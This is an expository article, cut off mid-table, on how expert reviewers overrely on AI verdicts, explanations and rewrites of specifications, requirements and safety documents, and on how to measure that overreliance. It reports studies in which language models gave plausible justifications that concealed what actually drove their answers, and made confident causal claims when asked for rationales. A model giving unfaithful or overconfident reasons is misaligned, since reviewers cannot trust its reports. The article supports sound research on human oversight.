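# Human overreliance on AI-written explanations and suggested revisions in expert document review

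## What overreliance means when an expert checks an AI's review

In expert document review, someone qualified to find a text's faults reads it before other people act on it. Engineers review specifications and code, funders review proposals, referees review scientific papers, and physicians review notes and prescriptions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do a first review of many of these documents. A model typically returns a verdict, an explanation that gives reasons for the verdict in ordinary prose, and often a suggested revision, which is replacement wording for all or part of a passage. A human expert then checks the result and takes responsibility for it.

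Overreliance is the usual name for what can go wrong at that last step. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. In document review, this means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, or no longer looking for what it missed. Overreliance differs from trust because it is a behavior rather than a feeling, so an engineer who distrusts a tool but clicks "accept" because it is late has still overrelied on it. The opposite failure, ignoring good advice, is underreliance; Ibrahim and colleagues recount that Parasuraman and Riley called the pair misuse and disuse in 1997. One account of why people overrely, presented for general readers in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations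 a Solution?* (2023), is that they weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right.

Take two sentences from an invented specification for a hospital's medicine refrigerator:

> The refrigerator shall keep its contents between 2 °C and 8 °C. If the temperature leaves this range for more than 10 minutes, the refrigerator shall sound an alarm and send a message to the duty pharmacist.

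Suppose a model returns the verdict "unclear". Its explanation is that "leaves this range" does not tell an engineer which temperatures should set off the alarm. Its suggested revision begins the second sentence with "If the temperature rises above 8 °C for more than 10 minutes" and keeps the rest of the sentence. The expert can accept, edit or reject the revision.

She should reject it. The sentence before gives the range, so the criticism is false. The new wording is also worse than the old, because it drops the alarm for cold, and freezing ruins many vaccines. But it reads well, and a reviewer with forty more requirements to check might accept it. She might also change "10 minutes" to "5 minutes" and feel that she had exercised some judgement, yet still leave out the lower limit.

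The model missed a real fault in the original. The passage does not cover a power cut, when the refrigerator will warm up and the alarm may have no electricity. A reviewer who read the passage without the model's criticisms might have asked about that, but one who is busy deciding whether "this range" is clear may miss it, even if she correctly rejects the false criticism.

Accepting bad advice and no longer looking for problems the AI missed are therefore separate failures, and the second is much harder to catch. An expert can check a false criticism against the document, but when the review omits a problem, there is nothing to check. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about legal documents drafted with AI: a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the draft points to a controlling precedent that it leaves out, and the only way to find it is to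 redo the work.

AI reviewers seem to be weak in the same place. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models checking clinical notes overlook omissions in particular, and none of the five types of remedy it tested brought detection back to a usable level. Human reviewers may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, physicians caught omissions and outright errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, but the task was different, so the comparison is loose. If the pattern holds for other documents, the expert's own search is most valuable for finding omissions, because the AI's critique (its list of faults) is least likely to prompt her to look for them.

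### Automation bias and anchoring

Both failures are older than language models. Researchers on aviation safety met them in cockpits and named the cause automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, split the resulting mistakes in two. People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. They make commission errors when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or against other evidence in front of them. The missed power cut is an omission error and the accepted rewrite is a commission error. (Williams uses the same two words for faults in the AI's text, which is a different thing.)

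Skitka's first experiment put 80 students through eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could err but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it, who had been watching for events themselves throughout. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, even though the aid led to errors that hardly occurred without it.

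An experiment on electronic prescribing comes closer to document review. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 senior medical students nine patient histories, each with a list of medicines to prescribe that contained one planted error. The researchers warned the students that computer alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check every alert against a built-in drug reference. Students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the real error in 77.8% of scenarios. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Because each faulty scenario combined a false alarm with a missing one, the false alarm may have drawn students away from the real error, much as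 a mistaken AI comment on one passage can draw a reviewer away from a real problem elsewhere.

These were students. Experts do somewhat better. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated aids. They concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

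Anchoring is a related idea that comes from research on how people estimate numbers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people start from a value at hand and adjust it, usually by too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the idea to AI advice, where the AI's decision becomes the anchor and limits which alternatives the human explores.

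Automation bias is deferring to advice because a machine gave it, while anchoring is staying close to whatever judgement one saw first. A colleague's verdict would also anchor a reviewer who read it before the document. Warning reviewers about machines therefore doesn't address anchoring, because it doesn't change the order in which they read. For the same reason, researchers value an independent assessment, a judgement that the reviewer records before seeing any AI output. A suggested revision is probably a strong anchor, since whoever edits it starts from its wording.

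### Plausible, correct and faithful reasons

In principle, an explanation helps the expert by letting her check the model's reasons. Whether it does in practice depends on which of three properties she responds to.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines plausibility as coherence with human reasoning and understanding, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the explanation only has to appear coherent, even if the underlying reasoning is invalid. An explanation is correct if what it says about the document is true and supports the verdict. It is faithful, by Agarwal and colleagues' definition, if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's output.

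The complaint about "leaves this range" is plausible but incorrect, and nobody can tell by reading it whether it is faithful. One could replace "this range" with "the range from 2 °C to 8 °C" and run the model again; if the verdict is still "unclear", the stated reason was probably not what produced it. Researchers use tests of this sort. In an example that Agarwal and colleagues reproduce, a model had to decide whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence about football. Swapping the order of the two answer options reversed the model's answer. The model gave a sensible-sounding justification each time, but neither mentioned the order of the options. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, treats such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It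 regards measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Correctness is what matters for the document in hand, since a true remark about power cuts is useful however the model produced it. Faithfulness matters when the expert uses the model's reasons to guess where else it will go wrong. Plausibility is the only one of the three that a reader can judge without doing any work, which is a problem because models so easily produce plausible reasons.

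In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four strong models of early 2026 six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 response in 200 held back from a causal claim. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship restored caution in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The models could therefore read the evidence carefully, but being asked for justification led them to a more confident reading. Asking a model for a reason for every verdict in a document review is a rather similar request.

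Readers are also poor judges of faithfulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems from the model DeepSeek R1. Some participants also saw the raw reasoning text R1 had generated before answering. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants then rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated R1's reasoning text helpful in 56.5% of cases and V3's argument helpful in 83%, even though V3 had not produced the answer.

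### How the usual measures hide overreliance

Two more terms help measure overreliance. Adherence is the share of cases in which the human's final judgement matches the AI's advice. It needs separate figures for right and wrong advice, because good review means high adherence to right advice and low adherence to wrong advice. An override is a final judgement that differs from the advice.

Some invented figures show why. An AI gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 items and is right on 80 of them. Reviewers who see only the verdicts follow 75% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Reviewers who also see the AI's reasons follow 90% of both, so the reasons have made them more compliant and unable to tell good advice from bad. The last two columns show the results if reviewers follow advice at the same rates but the AI is right on only 50 items.

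| | 80 right, no reasons | 80 right, reasons | 50 right, no reasons | 50 right, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 | 72 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Wrong advice followed (errors accepted) | 8 | 18 | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 12 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Final judgements that match the AI | 68 | 90 | 57.5 | 90 |
| Final judgements that are correct | 72 | 74 | 67.5 | 50 |

With the better AI, reasons raise the number of correct judgements from 72 to 74, which would look like a modest success in a study that reported only accuracy. But the number of errors reviewers accept also rises, from 8 to 18. Accuracy still improves because they override 12 fewer pieces of good advice. The reasons do net harm if accepting one error is more than 1.2 times as harmful as one needless override, which it surely is in the review of a medicine refrigerator.

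The gain also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the 100 items, reviewers without reasons get 60 + 15*p* correct and reviewers with reasons get 10 + 80*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.77. Below that, the reasons lower even the total number of correct judgements. At 0.5, they reduce it from 67.5 to 50, which is no better than chance. The reviewers are the same in both halves of the table. If a team tested its procedure on easy documents and then used it on hard ones, the AI's accuracy could fall below 0.77 without changing the team's agreement figure, which would stay at 90.

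Palod and colleagues' experiment produced a result similar to the left half of the table. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who also saw an argument for it accepted more right answers (74.0% against 60.4%) and slightly more wrong ones (58.0% against 54.2%), and their accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. With 25 participants in each group, each judging four wrong answers, the difference on wrong answers is too small to support a conclusion, but the accuracy figures alone would not show even a possible increase in wrong answers accepted.

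Trust ratings don't measure overreliance well either. Skitka's students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong directives. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that people can also report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI. Only 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure, although the review selected experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some objective way.

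A reviewer who accepts a false verdict from the AI was not necessarily misled by it, since some reviewers would have made the same mistake alone. In a more exact method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, researchers first record the reviewer's independent assessment, then look only at cases where it differs from the AI's. They count how often reviewers kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right. The method suits yes-or-no verdicts better than rewrites, because a reviewer may have no first answer to compare with a suggested rewrite.

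### What a study needs to detect it

Measuring overreliance requires a reference judgement, an answer that the study treats as correct, that is independent of the AI. It can come from a planted error, a known outcome, or a panel of experts who have not seen the model's output. If the panel members have read the AI's critique, they may be anchored by it and accept a false criticism themselves, and the study would then score every reviewer who accepts that criticism as correct.

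The study also has to include both right and wrong advice. If the AI is right on 98 of 100 items, each reviewer has only two chances to overrely, which is too few to show much. Palod and colleagues made half of their AI's answers wrong for this reason. This makes the study less realistic, because people who often catch a tool's mistakes may grow warier of it than they would be at work. Reporting adherence to right and wrong advice separately helps, because readers can then recompute the totals for a more accurate AI, as in the table, provided that reviewers would respond to its advice in the same way.

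To measure the effect of an AI's explanations, researchers must show some reviewers the AI's verdict without the explanation. Comparing people who see a full AI review with people who have no AI mixes the effect of the verdict with the effect of the explanation. The same goes for suggested revisions. To measure whether the AI leads reviewers to miss faults, researchers need planted errors that the AI doesn't flag and a group that works without AI, as in the experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues, because only that group shows what reviewers would have found by themselves.

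Finally, the participants should be people who could have found the fault without help. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

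## Software engineers judging an AI's verdicts on requirements

A software requirement states something a program must do or a limit it must respect. For a stopwatch app, a functional requirement might be that users can pause it with a button, and a non-functional one that it runs on Android 10 or higher. Developers build from requirements and testers test against them, so a bad one can cause problems long after it was written. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that correcting a faulty requirement costs about 8 times as much during design as at the start, about 100 times as much during integration and testing, and over 1,500 times as much once the system is in use.

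The international standard ISO 29148 lists nine characteristics that each requirement should have.

| Characteristic | What it asks of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Appropriate | It stays at the right level of detail and does not dictate the implementation |
| Complete | It contains everything a reader needs to understand it |
| Conforming | It follows the approved template |
| Correct | It accurately represents the need behind it |
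| Feasible | Developers can meet it within the project's constraints and at acceptable risk |
| Necessary | Removing it would leave a gap |
| Singular | It covers one thing only |
| Unambiguous | It allows one interpretation |
| Verifiable | Someone can prove, ideally by measuring, that the system meets it |

The alarm sentence in the refrigerator specification fails at least two of these. It is not singular, because it requires both an alarm and a message, and it is not complete, because it leaves out power cuts. A careful reader can find the first fault in the sentence itself, but finding the second takes knowledge of refrigerators and hospitals. It is harder still to judge whether the sentence is correct or necessary, because that depends on what the client wants.

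### Two rounds of judgement

Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements*, tested whether a language model could apply the nine characteristics. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For each requirement and characteristic, they gave the model a project description and a definition, and told it to answer yes or no, explain its decision and suggest an improved version of the requirement.

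The first document was a set of ten requirements for a stopwatch app, which Llama 2 wrote from a short description and the researchers deliberately left uncorrected. The second was a set of 63 requirements for DigitalHome, a smart-home prototype, from a public collection of real specifications. With nine characteristics to judge for each requirement, there were 90 judgements for the stopwatch app and 567 for DigitalHome.

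The reviewers had software engineering backgrounds and practical project experience, but did not have to be experts on requirements. At least four of them judged each item, and the majority decided. If there was no majority, or most were unsure, the researchers counted the item as flawed, assuming that a requirement that reviewers cannot agree on needs more work.

In the first round, the engineers made an independent assessment. In the second, they saw the model's verdict and explanation and said whether they agreed. Lubos and colleagues call this the bound assessment; here, it is called an informed assessment. The engineers also rated each explanation as plausible, implausible or neutral, and mostly judged the model's rewrites to be improvements.

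The researchers measured agreement between the engineers and the model with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. Two reviewers who each call a random 90% of requirements fine will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. Kappa subtracts that sort of agreement. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them says "flaw", then

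κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lubos and colleagues list the first-round verdicts on the stopwatch requirements item by item, so readers can count them.

| | Engineers: flaw | Engineers: no flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: flaw | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Model: no flaw | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 28 | 62 | 90 |

They agreed on 62 of 90 items, or 69%. They would have agreed on 48% by chance, so kappa is 0.21 divided by 0.52, or 0.40.

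Two other measures treat the engineers' verdicts as correct. Precision is the share of the model's flags that were real flaws, here 25 of 50, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the model flagged, here 25 of 28, or 0.89. A model that flags nearly everything can easily achieve high recall. For instance, Llama 2 flagged all ten stopwatch requirements as not singular, so it was certain to catch the three that the engineers had marked.

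Then the engineers read the model's reasons.

| | Stopwatch, independent | Stopwatch, informed | DigitalHome, independent | DigitalHome, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The model's verdicts were the same in both rounds, so the change in its scores came from the engineers' judgments. "Precision" in the informed columns is therefore the share of the model's flags that engineers accepted after reading its explanations for them, which is closer to adherence than to accuracy.

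The recall of 1.00 is the most worrying number in the table because it means the engineers' final list included no flaw that the model had missed. They had found three such flaws in the stopwatch requirements and about fifteen in DigitalHome (estimated from the published rates), but they dropped all of them after seeing that the model had not flagged them.

The published figures for the second round are not fully consistent. Lubos and colleagues write that the number of stopwatch items the model wrongly flagged fell from 25 to 5. With 50 flags, that would give a precision of 0.90, but they report 0.8837, which is 38 out of 43, and do not explain what happened to the other seven flags. The reported kappa is also inconsistent with this count, since five disagreements in 90 judgements would give about 0.89. Wrong flags clearly became less frequent, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Even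 if only 43 flags are counted, the engineers accepted at least 13 that they had not raised themselves.

### Correction or persuasion

Lubos and colleagues think the model corrected the engineers. They assume that reading its assessment gave people a new perspective, and suggest that such a tool could partly make up for reviewers' lack of experience.

The first three stopwatch requirements say that users start, pause and reset the stopwatch with a "prominent" button. The engineers had judged all three unambiguous and verifiable, and the model had judged them neither. A strict reader would agree with the model, because no tester can measure prominence. Only a handful of the model's flags stayed rejected, so the engineers probably changed their minds about some of these, and they were probably right if they did.

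The three flaws that disappeared look different. All of them concern the fourth requirement, that the app display the total time elapsed since the last reset. The engineers had independently marked it incomplete, ambiguous and out of line with the template, while the model had passed it on everything except "singular". Lubos and colleagues do not report the engineers' reasons, but one good reason would be that the app has a pause button. Read literally, the requirement includes paused time in the total, which is not how a stopwatch normally works, so a developer would have to ask. If that was the engineers' complaint, it was sound, and they dropped it when the model didn't flag it. The refrigerator's reviewer, by contrast, missed the power cut because she never looked for it.

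The same small document contains a likely correction and a likely case of overreliance, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the rise in kappa. The only reference judgements were the engineers' verdicts, which were no longer independent of the model in the second round. A planted error, or a panel of requirements experts who had not seen the model's output, would have shown which changes were improvements.

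A second group that judged the requirements again without the AI would also have helped, because people change their minds on a second look, especially about a criterion as loose as "appropriate". The engineers also answered a different question the second time. They first judged a requirement themselves, then said whether they agreed with a judgement already made, and agreeing is easier than disagreeing. Because they saw the verdict and the explanation together, it is unclear whether the explanation persuaded them or whether a "no" alone would have been enough.

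The rule for ties may have magnified all this. Suppose three of four engineers call a requirement fine, so it counts as fine. If the model's explanation changes one mind, the vote is tied and the requirement counts as flawed. The model flagged far more requirements than the engineers did, so if the same rule applied in the second round, a modest shift in individual opinion could have produced a large shift in the published figures.

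### Plausible reasons for verdicts the engineers rejected

In DigitalHome, the model flagged 342 of 567 items. The engineers had independently agreed with 43 of those flags, or 13%. (The rates imply that the engineers found 58 flaws in all, but the published totals for each characteristic allow at most 53.) After reading the model's explanations, they accepted roughly a third of its flags, so they did not defer to it blindly.

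The engineers still rated 70% to 100% of the model's explanations plausible, depending on the characteristic, and for six of the nine characteristics they rated all of them plausible. The contrast with their own judgments was starkest for the characteristic "correct". In the independent round, the engineers judged all 63 requirements correct, while the model judged 36 of them incorrect. The engineers then rated every explanation the model gave on that characteristic plausible. In the stopwatch project, they had agreed with three of the model's ten complaints about singularity, but found all ten explanations plausible.

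Lubos and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that the model can explain its verdicts, and hope the explanations will increase trust. But the ratings were nearly the same whether the engineers had agreed with a verdict or contradicted it in the first round. If reviewers find the reasons plausible either way, plausibility can't help them decide which flags to reject.

This early result comes from Llama 2, which newer models have long since overtaken. Llama 2 may have objected to nearly everything partly because the prompt always asked for an improved version, implying that something needed improving. Later models agree with people much more closely when they have detailed criteria. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), Claude 3 Opus reached a kappa of 0.87 against human ratings once it had the full rating guide. Engineers would likely agree with more than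 13% of a current tool's flags. There is less reason to think they would handle wrong verdicts better, because that depends on people rather than the model.

### Experts who approve of the output

Two later studies put AI explanations in front of working professionals, and both mainly asked whether they liked them.

*DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on GPT-4o that grades user stories, which are short requirements of the form "as a customer, I want this so that I can do that". The tool scores each story from 1 to 4 on whether it is independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable, explains the scores, and lists problems with suggested solutions. Four experts at two small German software companies first rated stories from their own projects themselves, five per company. A researcher then walked them through the tool's output for those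 stories (only three of the five at one company, for lack of time), led a group discussion and asked each expert to evaluate what they had seen.

Having the experts rate the stories before they saw the tool's assessments was a good choice, since it kept their ratings independent. But they never rated the stories again, so we can't tell whether the tool changed their minds. We can only tell how much they approved of the tool, and their approval was again higher than their agreement with it. At the second company, each expert's score for how estimable a story was matched the tool's on one story in five. Yet when the same two experts later rated the accuracy of the tool's assessments on the six criteria, their median ratings were 4 and 3 out of 4. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because scores that differed by one counted as mismatches. The experts did not agree very well with each other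 either. The rank correlation between the two experts' ratings was 0.40 at one company and 0.50 at the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Their comments are more useful than the scores. Experts at the second company felt that the tool searched for problems even where there were none. They also disliked the words "may" and "could" in its explanations and wanted more definite statements. That request is a little alarming because a hedge is one of the few signs in the text that a reviewer should check something herself. A developer who followed the feedback would remove that sign without making the tool more accurate.

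In *Requirements Ambiguity Detection and Explanation with LLMs*, Bashir, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) used requirements from three industrial datasets and found that giving the models ten relevant examples improved their detection of ambiguous requirements by 20.2% on average. Eight industry experts then rated the output for naturalness, adequacy, usefulness and relevance, with a mean score of 3.84 out of 5. This score also measures approval. We could learn about overreliance from it only if we knew whether it fell when the model was wrong, and the DigitalHome ratings suggest that it might not.

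### Reviewers tested against known answers

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, compared how 34 computer engineering undergraduates inspected requirements with and without ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1). The requirements were for two video games, Arkanoid in the first session and Snake a week later, and a different half of the students had ChatGPT each time. They looked for "smells", signs of possible trouble such as a vague pronoun, a weak verb or two contradictory numbers. Each game had about 40 requirements, roughly half of them with a smell, and three of the researchers had agreed on the right answers.

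Students scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT on a measure that combines precision and recall, and ChatGPT did not save them time. The uncertainty intervals around the two average scores overlap, so this is better evidence against a large benefit than for a definite harm. Broccia and colleagues also report that students who began with ChatGPT improved only about half as much between sessions as those who began without it, which would mean that it slowed their learning. That claim deserves less weight because each group did one session with the tool and one without, and this design cannot separate a difference in learning from the tool's immediate effect.

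The experiment also doesn't show why students did worse. The researchers compared the students' answers with the correct answers but not with what ChatGPT had told them, so they couldn't count how often someone accepted a bad suggestion or stopped looking. They measured the effect of having the tool, which is more informative than measuring approval but doesn't establish how much students relied on it.

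Among these engineering studies, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) comes closest to measuring overreliance itself. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is in effect a small requirement written in code, a line stating a condition that must hold at that point in the program, such as that a list is in order. The programmers were right about correct assertions 74% of the time and about incorrect ones 49% of the time, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

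Plain-language explanations did not help the engineers overall. Poor explanations seem to have reduced accuracy, cutting the odds of a right judgement by 42%, and they made programmers more confident. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is not overwhelming (*p* = 0.037), but one would expect confidence to rise as accuracy fell if readers were responding to how plausible the explanations sounded.

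### What newer models leave out

The harm this does depends on the mistakes a model makes, which have changed since Llama 2. Shefa and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2024 and April 2026, on 13 requirements for a small robotic device for the International Space Station. They used criteria from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, which lists nine criteria with the same names as those in ISO 29148. They left out "feasible" and "verifiable" because the documents did not contain enough information to judge them. Three evaluators from the team, two of them with decades of experience, judged every requirement separately, then agreed on a common answer. Each model did the task 100 times.

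Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Anthropic model at the time of the test, found a median of 33% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 11% of the items that had none. A typical run found about 10 of 30 flaws and raised about 10 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 74%, the same as a program that never flagged anything would have scored. GPT-5 found 47% of the flaws but wrongly flagged 24% of the items without any. The abstract attributes both the 47% and the 11% to a single model, but no model achieved both. The newer GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the flaws.

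Opus 4.7 was most likely to miss flaws that could not be identified from the text alone. Calculating from the published rates gives nine correctness flaws, and Opus 4.7 never found more than one of them in a run. It also found no necessity flaws in any of the 100 runs, but there seems to have been only one to find, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

No human reviewer read any of this output, so the benchmark measures neither reliance nor approval, but it does show what a reviewer would face. Llama 2 flagged 60% of the DigitalHome items, and the engineers' main job was to reject false complaints. Opus 4.7 makes fewer false complaints, and the larger danger is the twenty flaws it misses. The documents and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough. Still, if reviewers drop their own findings when a model doesn't flag a problem, as Lubos's engineers did, a model that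 flags fewer problems is not necessarily safer. *MARQ* (2026), a follow-up that supplies models with systems engineers' own rules for each criterion, also compares models with an answer key, without human reviewers.

### Hazard analyses and safety cases

Omissions matter most in safety engineering, where a document may exist mainly to list what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team reviews a plant's design and asks what would happen if, say, the pressure rose or the flow stopped. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that models wrote were valid. An engineer checking such a list would have to discard most of it and then look for the hazards it missed.

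*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an engineer reviewing an AI's list of hazards would mostly remove wrong entries rather than look for missing ones, because checking the list is a finite task with visible progress, while searching for omissions has no obvious end. The paper describes three other pressures: the AI's categories shape what the engineer thinks of as a hazard, she doubts hazards the AI did not list, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the work. In the paper's theory these effects multiply, so if each of the four left her with 80% of her ability to find hazards, together they would leave her with 41%.

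The theory has some basis, because doubting a hazard that the AI did not list is much like what happened to the three stopwatch flaws. But its numbers are estimates. For example, Siddique puts the share of effort that engineers spend on verification at 60% to 70%, but no experiment on hazard analysis supports that figure.

The same gap exists for safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA surveyed 14 works on using language models to write or attack such arguments. By their count, eight tested whether the idea was effective, by quizzing the models, comparing their output with arguments people had written, or comparing one model or prompt with another. In one test, a model fully matched more than half of the human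 objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that the published examples may have been in the models' training data, and that small academic examples omit much of what real certification demands. They also note that supervising an AI's argument is a different task from writing one, that nobody knows how well people do it, and that someone should test this experimentally.

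An engineer who asks another model for a second opinion might get an answer that depends on which model they ask. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) collected 960 AI reviews of human-written safety cases. The models gave similar overall ratings but disagreed about the individual criteria. For most criteria, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was negative, meaning the models agreed less than chance would predict.

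Nuclear regulators review safety documents over months or years, which gives them time to check but also to get used to a tool. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, worries most about aids that are right perhaps 95% of the time, because reviewers may have learned that checking is unnecessary by the time a serious error occurs. The argument is reasonable, but Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited and relies on studies of pilots, physicians and missile crews.

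## Judging text that an AI has rewritten or drafted

When a model flags a requirement as ambiguous, an engineer can reread the requirement and decide whether she agrees. A rewrite takes more checking, because she has to compare it with the original to see what it leaves out and find out whether anyone wants what it adds. She can't learn from the document whether the additions are wanted, because they come from outside it. The rewrite may also be better worded than the original, which makes its other changes easy to overlook.

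The ninth stopwatch requirement in the experiment by Lubos and colleagues is a good one to try this on. It asks for an app that is "optimized for performance" and runs "without significant lag or errors". The engineers found it ambiguous but thought it verifiable, while Llama 2 objected on both counts. Suppose a model proposes this instead (the wording is invented):

> The app shall respond to every tap on the Start, Pause or Reset button within 100 milliseconds.

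Two engineers would read this the same way, and a tester could measure it. But the project description is only for a simple app that measures time precisely, for purposes such as sports and cooking. Neither it nor the original requirement suggests that any client wants 100 milliseconds.

The figure could easily be wrong. If the app takes anywhere from 0 to 100 milliseconds to register each tap, a measured time can be off by as much as a tenth of a second, because the delays at the start and the end may not cancel out. The app would still pass its test. A cook wouldn't notice the error, but it would matter to a sprint coach because a tenth of a second can decide a race. The rewrite has also dropped the part about errors, so an app that responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally loses a lap time would also pass.

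The original requirement was obviously poor, and a developer who wondered what "significant" meant would probably have asked. The rewrite makes it look as though somebody has decided how fast the app should be, when nobody has, so the developer no longer has a reason to ask. A more careful suggestion would leave a blank for the number and identify who should fill it in.

### Tidy sentences and missing content

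Form and content differed in quality in much the same way in a study at Fincons, an IT consulting company. In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues (2025) gave three models summaries of meeting minutes and presentations, and had them write user stories for a system that manages the rights to films and other media. A program then checked the stories for structural faults, such as two features joined by "and". Two of the researchers scored the meaning, for instance whether a story described a concrete feature and gave a clear reason for it.

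| | Analysts | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User stories | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| With a fault of structure | 7 (37%) | 2 (10%) | 1 (7%) |
| Rejected for their meaning | 3 (16%) | 4 (20%) | 4 (29%) |

The two models wrote much better structured stories than the company's analysts, but the content was no sounder. The third model, GPT-3.5, did worse than the analysts on both structure and content. The samples are too small to show that the two models were worse than the analysts on content, but they do show that a reviewer would have been wrong to treat tidy structure as a sign of sound content.

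Some of the analysts' stories didn't appear in any model's output because the documents contained little or nothing about them. The analysts seem to have known these stories from working on the project. Newer models write better, but they also can't include a fact that nobody gave them.

Models can also drop content when they only have to rearrange it. *On Converting Natural Language Requirements into Semi-Formal Templates Using LLMs* (Roßkothen, Fuchß et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Okamoto and Kusumoto in which models reorganized whole specifications into a standard structure. The models got the structure right, but 20% of the requirements that the researchers checked by hand were missing.

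### What engineers thought of the rewrites

Lubos and colleagues also asked the engineers whether each of Llama 2's rewrites was an improvement. The table shows the share of rewrites they considered improvements and the number of requirements the model had flagged.

| Characteristic | Stopwatch: flagged | Stopwatch: improved | DigitalHome: flagged | DigitalHome: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7 | 100% | 51 | 66% |
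| Complete | 8 | 100% | 48 | 100% |
| Conforming | 5 | 100% | 21 | 100% |
| Correct | 4 | 100% | 36 | 100% |
| Feasible | 0 | – | 7 | 50% |
| Necessary | 0 | – | 15 | 50% |
| Singular | 10 | 90% | 58 | 66% |
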